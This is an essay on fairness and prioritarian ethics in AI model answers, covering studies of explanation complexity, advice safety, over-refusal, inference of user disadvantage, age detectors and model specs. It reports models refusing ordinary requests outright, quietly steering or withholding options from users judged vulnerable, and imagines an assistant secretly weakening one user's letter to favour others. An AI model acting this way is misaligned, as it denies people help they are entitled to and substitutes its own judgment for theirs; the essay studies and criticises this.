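Explanations are harder to judge than facts, because a good teacher adapts them to the student. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to the right things. They wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States, combining income, disability, type of college, location and other traits. Four models, three from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, explained the same mathematics and science problems for each profile. The researchers scored the explanations with three standard readability formulas, which rate text by school grade. A score of 8 is about right for a 13-year-old, and a score of 13 for a first-year university student.

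The gap in explanation complexity between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Single traits mattered much less. When GPT-4o-mini explained Indian entrance exam problems, its explanations were 0.43 grade levels more complex for high-income Indians than for low-income Indians, and the same gap among Americans was 0.61. Disability lowered the level in most tests, though one model raised it for disabled Indian students. Caste and race usually made no significant difference on their own.

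The profiles didn't state how well a student was doing, and the models gave too little weight to the clues that some profiles contained. The Indian Institutes of Technology admit students through a highly competitive exam, so anyone who attends one can presumably manage university mathematics. Yet even among students at these institutes, those from poorer families and lower castes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than their privileged classmates did. The models seem to have treated low income as a sign of low ability.

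A simpler explanation isn't always worse. Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so replacing "utilise" with "use" lowers a text's reading grade without changing its meaning. Gupta and colleagues say that simpler English may help students who aren't fluent in it, but they make no claim about which level teaches best.

One pair of explanations shows how a simpler explanation can leave a student without the answer. The problem was to find the phase angle between the current and the voltage when a lamp and a capacitor are connected to an alternating supply. For a rich student at an elite institute, the model went straight to the calculation and reached the answer, 60 degrees. For a poor, disabled, rural student at a state college, the reply included a promise to use everyday language and an explanation of what a lamp and a capacitor do, but it reached the limit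 of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving the angle. The first explanation scored 18.66 and the second 8.42.

The second student needed the answer and may well have needed the basics too, which would have taken a longer reply. A prioritarian who thought her worse off would have a reason to lift the length limit and spend more effort on her. Instead, her reply took the same effort as the first student's but left out the answer.

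Both explanations also contain the same mistake. They subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 and give the capacitor 100 volts. The capacitor's voltage is about 173, because the lamp's and capacitor's voltages peak at different times in an alternating circuit. Neither student would learn this from the readability score. The rich student can at least copy down a correct final answer, though he might have been better off not trusting it.

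Simplifying therefore seems harmless or helpful if the explanation still reaches its conclusion and the student knows that a fuller version exists and can ask for it. Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational systems offer several levels and let learners choose. Some students will choose badly, especially at first, but they can switch after reading a paragraph. If the model instead sets the level based on a student's family income, she doesn't know that there are other levels to switch to.

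### Advice that is safe for some people

An assistant's advice to put every spare pound towards a credit card debt is sound for someone with savings, but a user without any who follows it might be unable to pay the rent if her hours are cut.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured this kind of difference in health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received only a question, with no information about the user. People with professional experience in health care or finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients faced several risks at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. A judge rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for each client.

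The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe". The drop occurred with all three models and on both subjects.

The researchers next added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating that a judge who knew nothing of the client would give. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, sharing an average of 4.5 of the top five facts on health questions.

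So people seem to have a good idea of what an adviser needs to know. Part of the remaining gap may come from missing information, since the judge saw a profile with 14 items and the model saw at most five. An assistant could reduce that part by asking users for the missing details.

The judge was itself a model, OpenAI's o3, and no human experts checked its ratings. Its ratings may reflect the user's profile as much as the advice. It might mark down any advice to a client described as ill, alone and in debt, even an experienced debt adviser's. Having it rate some real advisers' answers would be a good way to test this. Kempermann and colleagues sensibly put more trust in the direction of the effect than in its size.

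Their definition of safety also covers only what happens when a user acts on advice. A refusal gives her no advice to act on, so it is hard to see how a refusal could be unsafe by this measure. To decide how cautious an assistant should be, we also have to count what people lose when it doesn't answer.

### Answering, refusing and something in between

Suppose that 1,000 adults ask an assistant how to start fasting two days a week. A full answer is mildly useful to 950 of them, raising each person's wellbeing by 2 units. The other 50 are vulnerable, perhaps because they take insulin or are recovering from an eating disorder, and following the full answer would lower each person's wellbeing by 30 units. Refusing leaves everyone's wellbeing unchanged, so we can set its value at zero.

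The assistant could also give a guarded answer that first names the people who shouldn't fast without seeing a doctor, then describes a mild form of fasting and leaves out the strict ones. Some readers would find this tiresome, so it is worth only 1.5 to each of the 950. Most of the 50 would heed the warning but a few wouldn't, so the average loss among the 50 would be 5.

| Policy | Each of the 950 | Each of the 50 | Total at equal weight | Total if the 50 count double |
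|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | +2 | −30 | 400 | −1,100 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarded answer | +1.5 | −5 | 1,175 | 925 |

If the only options were a full answer or a refusal, the principles would conflict. The full answer produces 1,900 units of benefit and 1,500 of harm, so a utilitarian would answer. A prioritarian who multiplied the harm to the vulnerable by more than 1,900/1,500, or about 1.27, would refuse. That is a small weight, since Ana's weight relative to Ben was 2 even under the square-root rule.

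A prioritarian might refuse even if the 50 started no worse off than anyone else, because losing 30 would leave them worse off than the others. If everyone starts at 36, then under the square-root rule a rise to 38 adds about 0.164 for each of 950 people, a total of 156. A fall to 6 subtracts about 3.55 for each of 50 people, a total of 178.

The guarded answer removes most of the conflict. It is better than the full answer unless the vulnerable count less than 0.38 times as much as everyone else, and better than refusing until they count 5.7 times as much. Utilitarians and all but the most demanding prioritarians would choose it. Supporters of maximin would still refuse if the 50 are the worst off or would become so, because even the guarded answer leaves them 5 units worse off than a refusal would.

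Even that depends on what people do after a refusal. Someone who wants to fast can find a plan in seconds, often from a source with no warnings. If nine or more of the 50 then followed a plan as harmful as the full answer, they would lose at least 270 units in total, compared with 250 under the guarded answer. Refusing would then be worse for the vulnerable group itself.

These numbers are invented, and a different set could favour refusing. If the guarded answer left each vulnerable person worse off by 29, it would be little better for them than the full one. But the example shows why a developer should look for a third option before arguing about priority weights. Models may not be good at finding one. In tests with questions related to eating disorders, *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) classes 64.3 percent of replies as total refusals, 35.46 percent as no refusal and only 0.24 percent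 as partial refusals, which held back one part of the answer and gave the rest. Some unrefused replies may have carried warnings, and some prompts used misleading stories to get an answer, so refusing them may have been right.

Stated disadvantage improves the choice further, because the assistant can tailor its answer to a person who mentions her insulin and give everyone else the default. The more of the 50 who state their disadvantage, the less reason there is to burden the 950 with a guarded default. With these figures, the full answer becomes the better default once fewer than 19 of the 50 stay silent, or fewer than ten if their losses count double.

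Relying on users to state a disadvantage works only if stating it gets them better help. A woman who mentions her diabetes and gets a refusal will probably leave it out next time, and the assistant will then give her an answer meant for people without diabetes.

### Protection and paternalism

Paternalism means restricting or steering someone for their own good without their agreement. A man might tell an assistant that he has gambling debts and ask for help applying for a fourth loan. The assistant would fill in the form at once for a user who had mentioned no debts, but should it do the same for him?

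One reason to treat him differently is that he has more to lose. A wealthy borrower who makes a mistake pays some extra interest, while this man could lose his home, and he has no accountant to catch the error. He may also be under too much pressure to read the terms carefully. He mentioned the gambling himself, presumably because he thought it mattered, and an adviser who ignored it would be negligent, even if that looked respectful. Most people already accept extra protection for some groups. Few parents, for example, would call it an insult that OpenAI has begun to test its models against separate safety standards for teenagers, as the company said in August 2026.

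His critics' best reply is that the borrower isn't a teenager and isn't asking the assistant whether he should borrow. The fourth loan may replace three more expensive ones, in which case refusing to help keeps him poor. He has to live with the result, and he knows things about his life that he hasn't typed. He mentioned the gambling to get better help with his decision, not to hand the decision over. A bank that turns him down must often give a reason, and he can try another bank, but he may never notice if an assistant quietly steers him away.

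Relational egalitarians would add that Alexei has been treated as less than a full adult, but the objection doesn't depend on their view. Even someone who cares only about results should worry about how accurately models infer what a disadvantage implies. Claude 3 Opus treated Alexei's schooling as a reason not to tell him about ovulation. The models in Gupta and colleagues' tests treated poverty as a lack of ability. When a model's inference is wrong, protecting the user on that basis can easily do more harm than the risk it was meant to prevent.

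Both sides can find support in how autistic people reacted to advice from language models. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised against social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found this advice affirming because it took their need for rest seriously. Others called it infantilising and worried that it would leave vulnerable people lonelier.

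A sample of eleven people is too small to show which reaction is more common. Both groups may well have been right about themselves. Going home is good advice for someone who dreads the bar and bad advice for someone who is nervous but badly wants friends, and a model can't infer from the word "autistic" which of them is asking.

The harm may also be invisible in any single answer. Staying in on one tired evening does little harm, but if an assistant leans towards that advice every week, the user could lose their social life. Das similarly warned that a series of reasonable decisions can add up to an injustice. A developer who checked only whether each answer was safe would approve all of the assistant's answers.

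The dispute is easier to settle for some kinds of caution than for others. Telling the man with gambling debts the total cost of the loan and asking what it is for gives him more to decide with, so it is hard to call that paternalism, though he may find it annoying. Leaving out the cheapest lender because he might be tempted deprives him of an option, and he can't object if he isn't told. Users and mental health professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) made a similar distinction. Both groups wanted assistants to ask clarifying questions before refusing and to match their caution to the level of risk. Some users had felt insulted when a model misread what they wanted.

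Outright restriction is easiest to defend when a person describes a grave and immediate danger in their own words. Anyone who writes that they have taken an overdose, rich or poor, needs emergency help before anything else, and giving it is a response to what they have said is happening. Refusing someone because they are poor, foreign or autistic is a response only to the sort of person they are, and the evidence for trusting a model with that judgement is weak.

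Goel and colleagues worked with a clinician to write and test instructions for sorting messages into crisis, elevated and standard concern and responding to each. With these instructions, the models offered crisis services in 93 to 100 percent of replies and blamed distress on the writer's identity in under 1 percent. They also mentioned people's identities much less often overall, so someone whose troubles do come from being an immigrant might have to say so more than once before the assistant addresses it.

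## Inferring disadvantage from a conversation

Few people mention their income or schooling before they ask an assistant for help. Suppose a tenant types, "landlord say i got 14 days to go can he do that". A model could pick up cues from her spelling, her dialect and the topic, since people facing eviction tend to be poor. The app may also detect that her phone is old, and its memory may include a question she asked about food banks last month. From these cues the model might infer that she is poor and left school early. It might then change its answer, perhaps by using shorter words, adding a warning or not mentioning her right to a hearing.

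Each step can go wrong on its own. The writer may be a solicitor typing with one thumb on a train. If she is poor, she may still know a lot about housing law. Even if the guess is correct, it would be wrong to leave out the hearing.

### How well models guess

A model seems able to infer very little about a user's background from a single conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on about 7,500 real conversations whose users had reported their backgrounds. Kimi guessed education correctly 33 percent of the time, no better than picking one of the three levels at random. Always guessing the most common level would have been right about 60 percent of the time. Kimi beat that strategy only on gender (59 percent against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). The researchers had switched off its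 step-by-step reasoning, so it might do somewhat better in normal use.

A model can infer more from months of conversations. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated things like their age or religion, and asked a Llama model to guess such traits from the rest. They scored its guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses members of a group or puts outsiders in it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Among 212 Indian participants who answered extra questions, it scored 0.78 for education and 0.56 for income.

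These scores can overstate a model's ability when one group is much larger than the others. Of the 212 Indians, 174 were men, so labelling everyone a man would have scored about 0.74 for gender. The education score may also be inflated if most of them had degrees.

The mistakes also followed a pattern. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. The model misclassified about half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. If an assistant relied on such guesses to offer older people extra help, a 60-year-old who asked about 3D modelling would probably never get it.

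Income, which would interest a prioritarian most, is hard to guess from other records too. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) compared guesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro and human judges made from the advertisements a person sees online. Gemini got education right 51 percent of the time and employment 53 percent, compared with 34 and 38 percent for the human judges, but both struggled with income.

Writing style might seem a better guide to social class. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues took posts and video captions from online communities about poverty and frugality, and from others about expensive hobbies such as golf and sailing. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and asked them to write the rest. They compared the results with the originals on 94 features of style,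 such as word length and pronoun use.

The models adapted only slightly. For example, they used words of similar length for both groups, although the wealthier writers used longer words. When the researchers told the models the writer's status, all four exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the poorer writers had and longer words than the richer writers had. In a further test, a longer opening helped one model match the wealthier style slightly better than the poorer one.

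This doesn't prove that the models failed to recognise class, since a model might recognise a style without imitating it. The researchers also inferred people's status from the communities they posted in, and some people who discuss frugality are comfortably off. But the exaggeration suggests that attaching a label like "low income" to a user's account may lead the model to respond with a caricature of how poor people talk.

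### Changed answers without a clear guess

Models change their answers after reading a user's earlier messages, even if nobody asks them to. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations before unrelated questions about medicine, law, politics, benefits and pay. The right answers didn't depend on who was asking. In some of these subjects, the two models they tested responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions.

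For the yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model would say yes, so a small, consistent shift counts as a difference even if nearly everybody gets the same answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment on other models and recorded the models' actual answers. Where groups differed reliably, the two furthest apart received different answers to at most two questions in 50, and their recommended salaries differed by $342 on average. The recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

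The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of these larger differences. The models recommended asking for a higher salary after a conversation about luxury travel, and a lower one after a conversation about job hunting or a tight budget. But they were more likely to tell people who had talked about job hunting that they qualified for government benefits, and less likely to tell people who had talked about luxuries. A user who is short of money might therefore get worse advice about pay and more encouraging advice about benefits, which doesn't fit any principle of distribution.

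A topic can act as a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for group membership. Younger people talk more about looking for work, so they receive slightly lower salary recommendations on average, although the model may never have guessed their age. The bias is therefore hard to remove by forbidding such guesses. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, but this helped only with political questions.

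A developer can't rule out such effects by testing one cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) signalled race through names, dialect, past conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2. The shifts were much more alike for Black and White users signalled in the same way (a correlation of 0.98) than for users of the same race signalled in different ways (0.66). In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users under some signals and White users under others.

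Researchers also disagree about whether stating a person's group reduces or increases a model's bias. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), models that avoided stereotypes when a question named a group used them when it only hinted at the group. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when the model only read text written in it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found the strongest bias with the most explicit cues. The three papers used different tasks, so all of their findings may be right.

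### When half the flags are wrong

Suppose a company builds a detector for disadvantage, and 200 of its 1,000 users are disadvantaged. The detector correctly flags 80 percent of the disadvantaged users, or 160 people, and misses the other 40. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the remaining 800 users, which is another 160 people. Only half of the people it flags are disadvantaged, even though it classifies 80 percent of each group correctly, because users who aren't disadvantaged outnumber those who are by four to one.

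Whether to use it depends on what happens to the people it flags. Let G be the gain in wellbeing when a disadvantaged person gets the special treatment instead of the standard one, L the loss when anybody else gets it, and P the priority weight on the disadvantaged person's gain. The company has three options:

| Policy | Disadvantaged users treated specially | Others treated specially | Change in weighted wellbeing |
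|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Special treatment for those flagged | 160 | 160 | 160PG − 160L |
| Special treatment for all | 200 | 800 | 200PG − 800L |

Targeting beats the standard treatment when 160PG > 160L, or PG > L. It beats special treatment for all when 160PG − 160L > 200PG − 800L, or PG < 16L. Targeting is therefore the best of the three only when the weighted gain, PG, is between 1 and 16 times the loss, L.

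Suppose the special treatment is a more guarded answer about loans, which benefits each disadvantaged user who gets it by 5 and harms anyone else who gets it by 2. A utilitarian, for whom P is 1, would target it, because targeting produces a net gain of 480 and giving it to everybody produces a net loss of 600. A prioritarian would agree until P passed 6.4, and would then give it to everybody, because the benefit to the 40 disadvantaged people the detector misses would outweigh the added harm to others. If the guarded answer benefited a disadvantaged user by only 1, a utilitarian would drop it, while a prioritarian with a P above 2 would still target it.

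The same reasoning works for any detector. If a share d of users are disadvantaged, and the detector flags a share h of them and a share f of the others, then PG/L must lie between

(1 − d)f / (dh) and (1 − d)(1 − f) / (d(1 − h))

If only 50 of the 1,000 users were disadvantaged, the same detector would flag 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly, and the lower limit would rise from 1 to 4.75. If a detector is useless, flagging both groups equally often, the two limits are equal. With 200 disadvantaged users, both would be 4, so targeting would never be the best policy, however much priority we gave to the worse off. Kimi's guesses about education may be almost as uninformative.

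Giving wrongly flagged people a weight of 1 probably makes the calculation too favourable to targeting. A detector that relies on spelling will flag dyslexic people and people writing in their second language. Many of them won't be poor, but some will be badly off in other ways, so their losses should get extra weight too. They will also keep writing the same way, so the detector will keep wrongly flagging the same people.

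### What a wrong flag costs

Extra effort rarely harms someone who gets it by mistake, so L may be close to zero or even negative, and a company with spare capacity doesn't need the detector. If capacity is short, a wrong flag harms whoever has to wait longer as a result. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a stronger reasoning model. Someone flagged by mistake, such as a student joking about dying of boredom, would lose a few seconds at most.

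Extra caution directly harms people who are wrongly flagged. A nurse whose typing looks careless, for example, might not be told the dose she asked about. Caution may also harm people who are correctly flagged, if it means refusing or leaving things out. G is then negative, and a better detector would only direct the harm at disadvantaged people more accurately. Raising the priority weight doesn't help either, because the weight multiplies a loss.

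A wrong guess about a user's disadvantage usually has the longest effect when it reduces what she can do with the AI. A wrong guess within a conversation may affect one answer, and she can correct it in her next message. But if a company moves her account to a restricted version, she loses tools on every later request until she notices and appeals. A company should therefore want much stronger evidence before removing a tool than before adding a paragraph of explanation.

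### Age and distress detectors in use

The largest test of inference so far concerns age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the times of day the person is active and how long the account has existed. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. One reason for such a system is that some people lie about their age.

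Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age-prediction system classed minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. The Decoder cites about 100 million under-age users a week, which at that rate would mean about 12 million mistakes. Errors in the other direction could be almost as numerous even at a much lower error rate. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and wrongly classed 1 percent of them as minors, 9 million adults would get the version for teenagers.

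Those adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says that an outside company, Persona, checks these and deletes them within seven days, and that OpenAI never receives them. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that people still have to hand over more personal details because the system misjudged their age.

Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American charity Common Sense Media, suggest that the system can also be slow to act. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that the institute's testers used adult accounts to send roughly 1,000 messages over a week about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark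 about how people develop "at 13", so the model in the conversation had the right information, but the separate system that decides how to treat the account didn't act on it.

We can't tell from this test how many real teenagers the system misses. Adults posing as children may log in at adult hours, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on habits. But a child could have many conversations in that week.

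Distress is easier to infer from a message than income is, because people often describe it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Fowler reports that when clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was necessary, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of responses before the teenage version launched in August and 23 percent afterwards.

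Parents who link their account to a child's can receive alerts about serious danger. The testers received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after discussing suicide or self-harm for up to an hour. They received four alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says some failures happened well after that period.

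Alerts are difficult partly because crises are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve an acute crisis, and that a detector finds 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 90 conversations correctly and 999 wrongly. That may be acceptable if a flag only brings in a more careful model, but it would be intolerable if every flag sent a message to a relative. OpenAI seems to recognise the difference. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes alerts to a person the user has chosen, which are sent only after a trained reviewer has checked each one. OpenAI also uses summaries to remind the model of earlier signs of danger. Mistakes matter less there, and OpenAI reports that users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries.

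Age is also much easier to determine than disadvantage, because everyone has a date of birth and a document can prove it. A company that flagged people as disadvantaged would first have to choose a measure of disadvantage, and anyone disputing the flag might have to send in a payslip.

### Reasons not to know

If inference is so unreliable, perhaps an assistant should avoid learning about status altogether. It can't talk down to the tenant for being poor if it doesn't know that she is. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses "deliberate ignorance", the choice not to seek or use available information. Orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen have hired more women, and scientific journals hide authors' names from reviewers.

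Privacy is another reason for caution about inferring disadvantage. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages, so companies already hold a lot of information that people chose to share. But users never supplied an inferred label, may not know it exists and can't easily correct it. Zaman and Garimella also warn that companies could use such inferences to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. If a woman is labelled as poor and in debt, a company could use that label to explain her loan more clearly or to advertise another loan to her.

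The argument against ignoring people's race or gender is that it can hide their need. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that chose patients for extra care without using their race. It used past spending as a measure of illness, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so it gave them lower risk scores than White patients in comparable health. They also report that women released before trial reoffend less often than men with similar records. A risk score that leaves out gender therefore overstates the danger women pose, and including it would keep fewer people in custody without making the public less safe.

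Hiding a user's background from an assistant is also harder than hiding a violinist behind a screen at an audition, because the tenant's wording of her question reveals her background. Removing explicit statements about background didn't stop the model in Zaman and Garimella's study from guessing it. A developer could rewrite each message in standard English before it reached the model, but the rewriting might lose the meaning, and the topic could still reveal the user's background.

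It may be right to ignore information about a person's background at one stage and use it at another. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury that decides on guilt, but use it in sentencing. A company could similarly keep guesses about income and education out of individual answers, but run regular tests with volunteers who have reported their backgrounds. The answers would then depend less on unreliable guesses, and the company would still find out if poorer users were getting worse help. This seems better than either ignoring users' backgrounds entirely or keeping a hidden profile of every user, though the tests would need enough volunteers from the groups that are easiest to overlook.

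### Helping without a guess

The assistant can ask questions instead of inferring disadvantage. This works best if it asks about a fact that changes the answer, such as whether the tenant has received anything in writing, and not about her social position. Questions take time, though, and some people will be too embarrassed or hurried to answer.

Some users will also lie if claiming hardship brings better service, just as someone could add spelling mistakes to fool a detector. But many would have to lie before half of the claims were wrong, as half of the detector's flags were. If all 200 disadvantaged users said they were disadvantaged, it would take false claims from 200 of the other 800. People have little reason to lie to get extra warnings or simpler words. They have more reason to lie for free use of an expensive model, and then the company may need proof.

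An assistant can avoid labelling users by offering them all the same choice of a short answer, a step-by-step explanation or a draft letter. The solicitor on the train can take the short answer and the tenant the explanation, or the other way round. Some people will choose badly at first, as some students do when they pick their own level of explanation, so switching should be easy.

An assistant can also respond to what a person shows she understands. If the tenant asks whether "notice" means that she must leave tonight, it should explain the word, whatever her schooling. This approach allows for people being advantaged at some tasks and not at others. *ProfiLLM* (2025) describes a system that estimates a user's skill in computer security from her messages and updates the estimate as she writes. A security expert may know nothing about tenancy, so an assistant shouldn't apply the estimate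 from one subject to the other. The system was tested with simulated users, and real people may be harder to read. Still, a person's next message tends to reveal a mistake about her understanding, while a mistake about her income may never come to light. The method fails people who are too confused to reply, and it can't detect that someone who understands a loan perfectly has no savings.

Giving everyone the same high standard of answer helps even users who say nothing about themselves. This suits anything that barely inconveniences other users, such as plain words, the deadline in the first line and a clear statement of the right to a hearing. In the base-rate example, these are cases where PG is more than 16 times L. The standard can't cover everything, because an answer that explained every term and every exception would be too long for almost anyone.

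These methods work well together. The assistant could tell the tenant straight away that a landlord's letter may not be enough to make her leave, and that the rules depend on where she lives. It could then ask for her location and the wording of the notice, and offer to draft a reply. A wealthy tenant would get the same help, and neither would have to prove anything. But if the company had capacity to give only one of them its best model, these methods would not show which tenant was worse off over her life as a whole. To find that out, the company would need reliable information from outside the conversation.

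## Where a principle could be applied: conversation, training, price or public policy

A government already holds much of that information, including who earns little, who claims a disability benefit and who has children to support. It can help these people through taxes and benefits without guessing their circumstances from their spelling. A company that sells an assistant knows less about its customers, but it trains the model and sets the prices. The assistant has only the user's messages and perhaps some stored notes, and it controls only its reply. Someone who favours a prioritarian tax system may therefore have good reasons to oppose an assistant applying the same principle in a single conversation.

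### Loyalty to the person asking

Suppose Ben asks for help with his job application, and the assistant writes him a weaker letter than it could because other users need the computing time more. He would probably feel cheated, as he would if his solicitor prepared his case badly so that she could spend more time on poorer clients.

There are practical reasons for loyalty too. An assistant normally handles each conversation separately, so it can't tell whether the effort it withholds from Ben will reach Ana or leave a processor idle, and neither can Ben. If assistants sometimes held back for the sake of strangers, he wouldn't know whether a short answer meant that his question was simple or that someone else had taken priority.

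But an assistant's loyalty to its user doesn't determine how much effort should be available for each user. A hospital doctor does her best for each patient with beds and drugs that other people have rationed. Similarly, an AI company could decide how much computation each request may use, perhaps with some priority for the worse off, and the assistant would do its best for every user within that limit. The company could publish and defend the limit, which would be much harder if the assistant made a fresh judgement in every conversation.

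The companies' published rules fit this division of labour fairly well. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec has five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is care, which includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", and another is helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

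Those two values could conflict when a user is vulnerable. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. This rules out secretly steering the man with gambling debts away from the cheapest lender.

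OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. A model that shifted effort from Ben to Ana without being told to would be overstepping its role, even if a prioritarian approved of the result.

Anthropic puts slightly more weight on users as a whole. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models and, Anthropic writes, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". It includes fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the many values Claude should weigh. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and look for the reply that would be the best policy for all of them, as we did for the thousand parents who asked about paracetamol. The method covers only people who send the same message,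 so it gives no reason to shorten Ben's letter for Ana's sake. It also leaves open whether harm to the worst-off senders should count for more than the same harm to others.

Age is the clearest case of a company openly treating one group differently because of its vulnerability. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put "prevention, transparency, and early intervention" first. Teenagers, parents and critics can read and dispute these principles. None of the provisions above ranks adults by income or schooling, which seems wise because models are bad at guessing both.

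Users can change much of this themselves. Under the current Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models can give instructions within those limits, and users can give instructions within the limits set by both. So a legal advice charity could instruct its assistant to go through every tenant's notice line by line, and a tenant in a hurry could ask it to stop. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override some of OpenAI's principles, and that even an implied preference can override weaker defaults.

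### What training rewards

An assistant learns most of its behaviour in training, so a company that wants to favour anyone systematically would probably start there. But a developer can easily train for fairness without addressing the distributive question of whether to accept worse answers for one group in return for better answers for another. For example, one of the principles that Anthropic (2023) listed for choosing between responses favours whichever response most respects "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". This helps a model choose between two answers to the same person, but it doesn't help the developer decide on trade-offs between groups.

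The training objective makes that decision, whether or not anyone intends it to. Developers commonly adjust a model to raise its average reward:

J = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Each r is the score of one reply, and n is the number of replies. The formula has the same form as average utilitarianism. A gain of one point adds 1/n to the average whoever receives it, so one-point gains for ten people outweigh a nine-point loss for one person.

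The formula measures approval rather than wellbeing. It also counts replies rather than people, so someone whose messages supply 200 training examples counts twenty times as much as someone who supplies ten. Developers often derive the scores from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Those choices show which answer a rater prefers, but a utilitarian also needs to know how much she would gain from it, such as whether it would save her a minute or keep her from losing her home.

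Suppose that 900 of an assistant's 1,000 users write fluently and 100 are still learning the language. The developer can choose between three versions of the model, with average scores out of 100:

| Version | Fluent writers | Learners | Average | Average if each learner counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 86 | 82.7 |
| B | 88 | 66 | 85.8 | 84 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A has the highest ordinary average, a fifth of a point above B's, although B would give each learner 16 points more than A and each fluent writer only two fewer. Maximin selects C, which gives each learner four points more than B and each fluent writer 18 fewer. A developer who gives learners' points extra weight will prefer B to A once the weight passes 1.125, and will prefer C to B only if it passes 40.5. Requiring every group to score at least 60 also leads to B. Most people who care at all about the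 learners could therefore agree on B without settling their philosophical differences.

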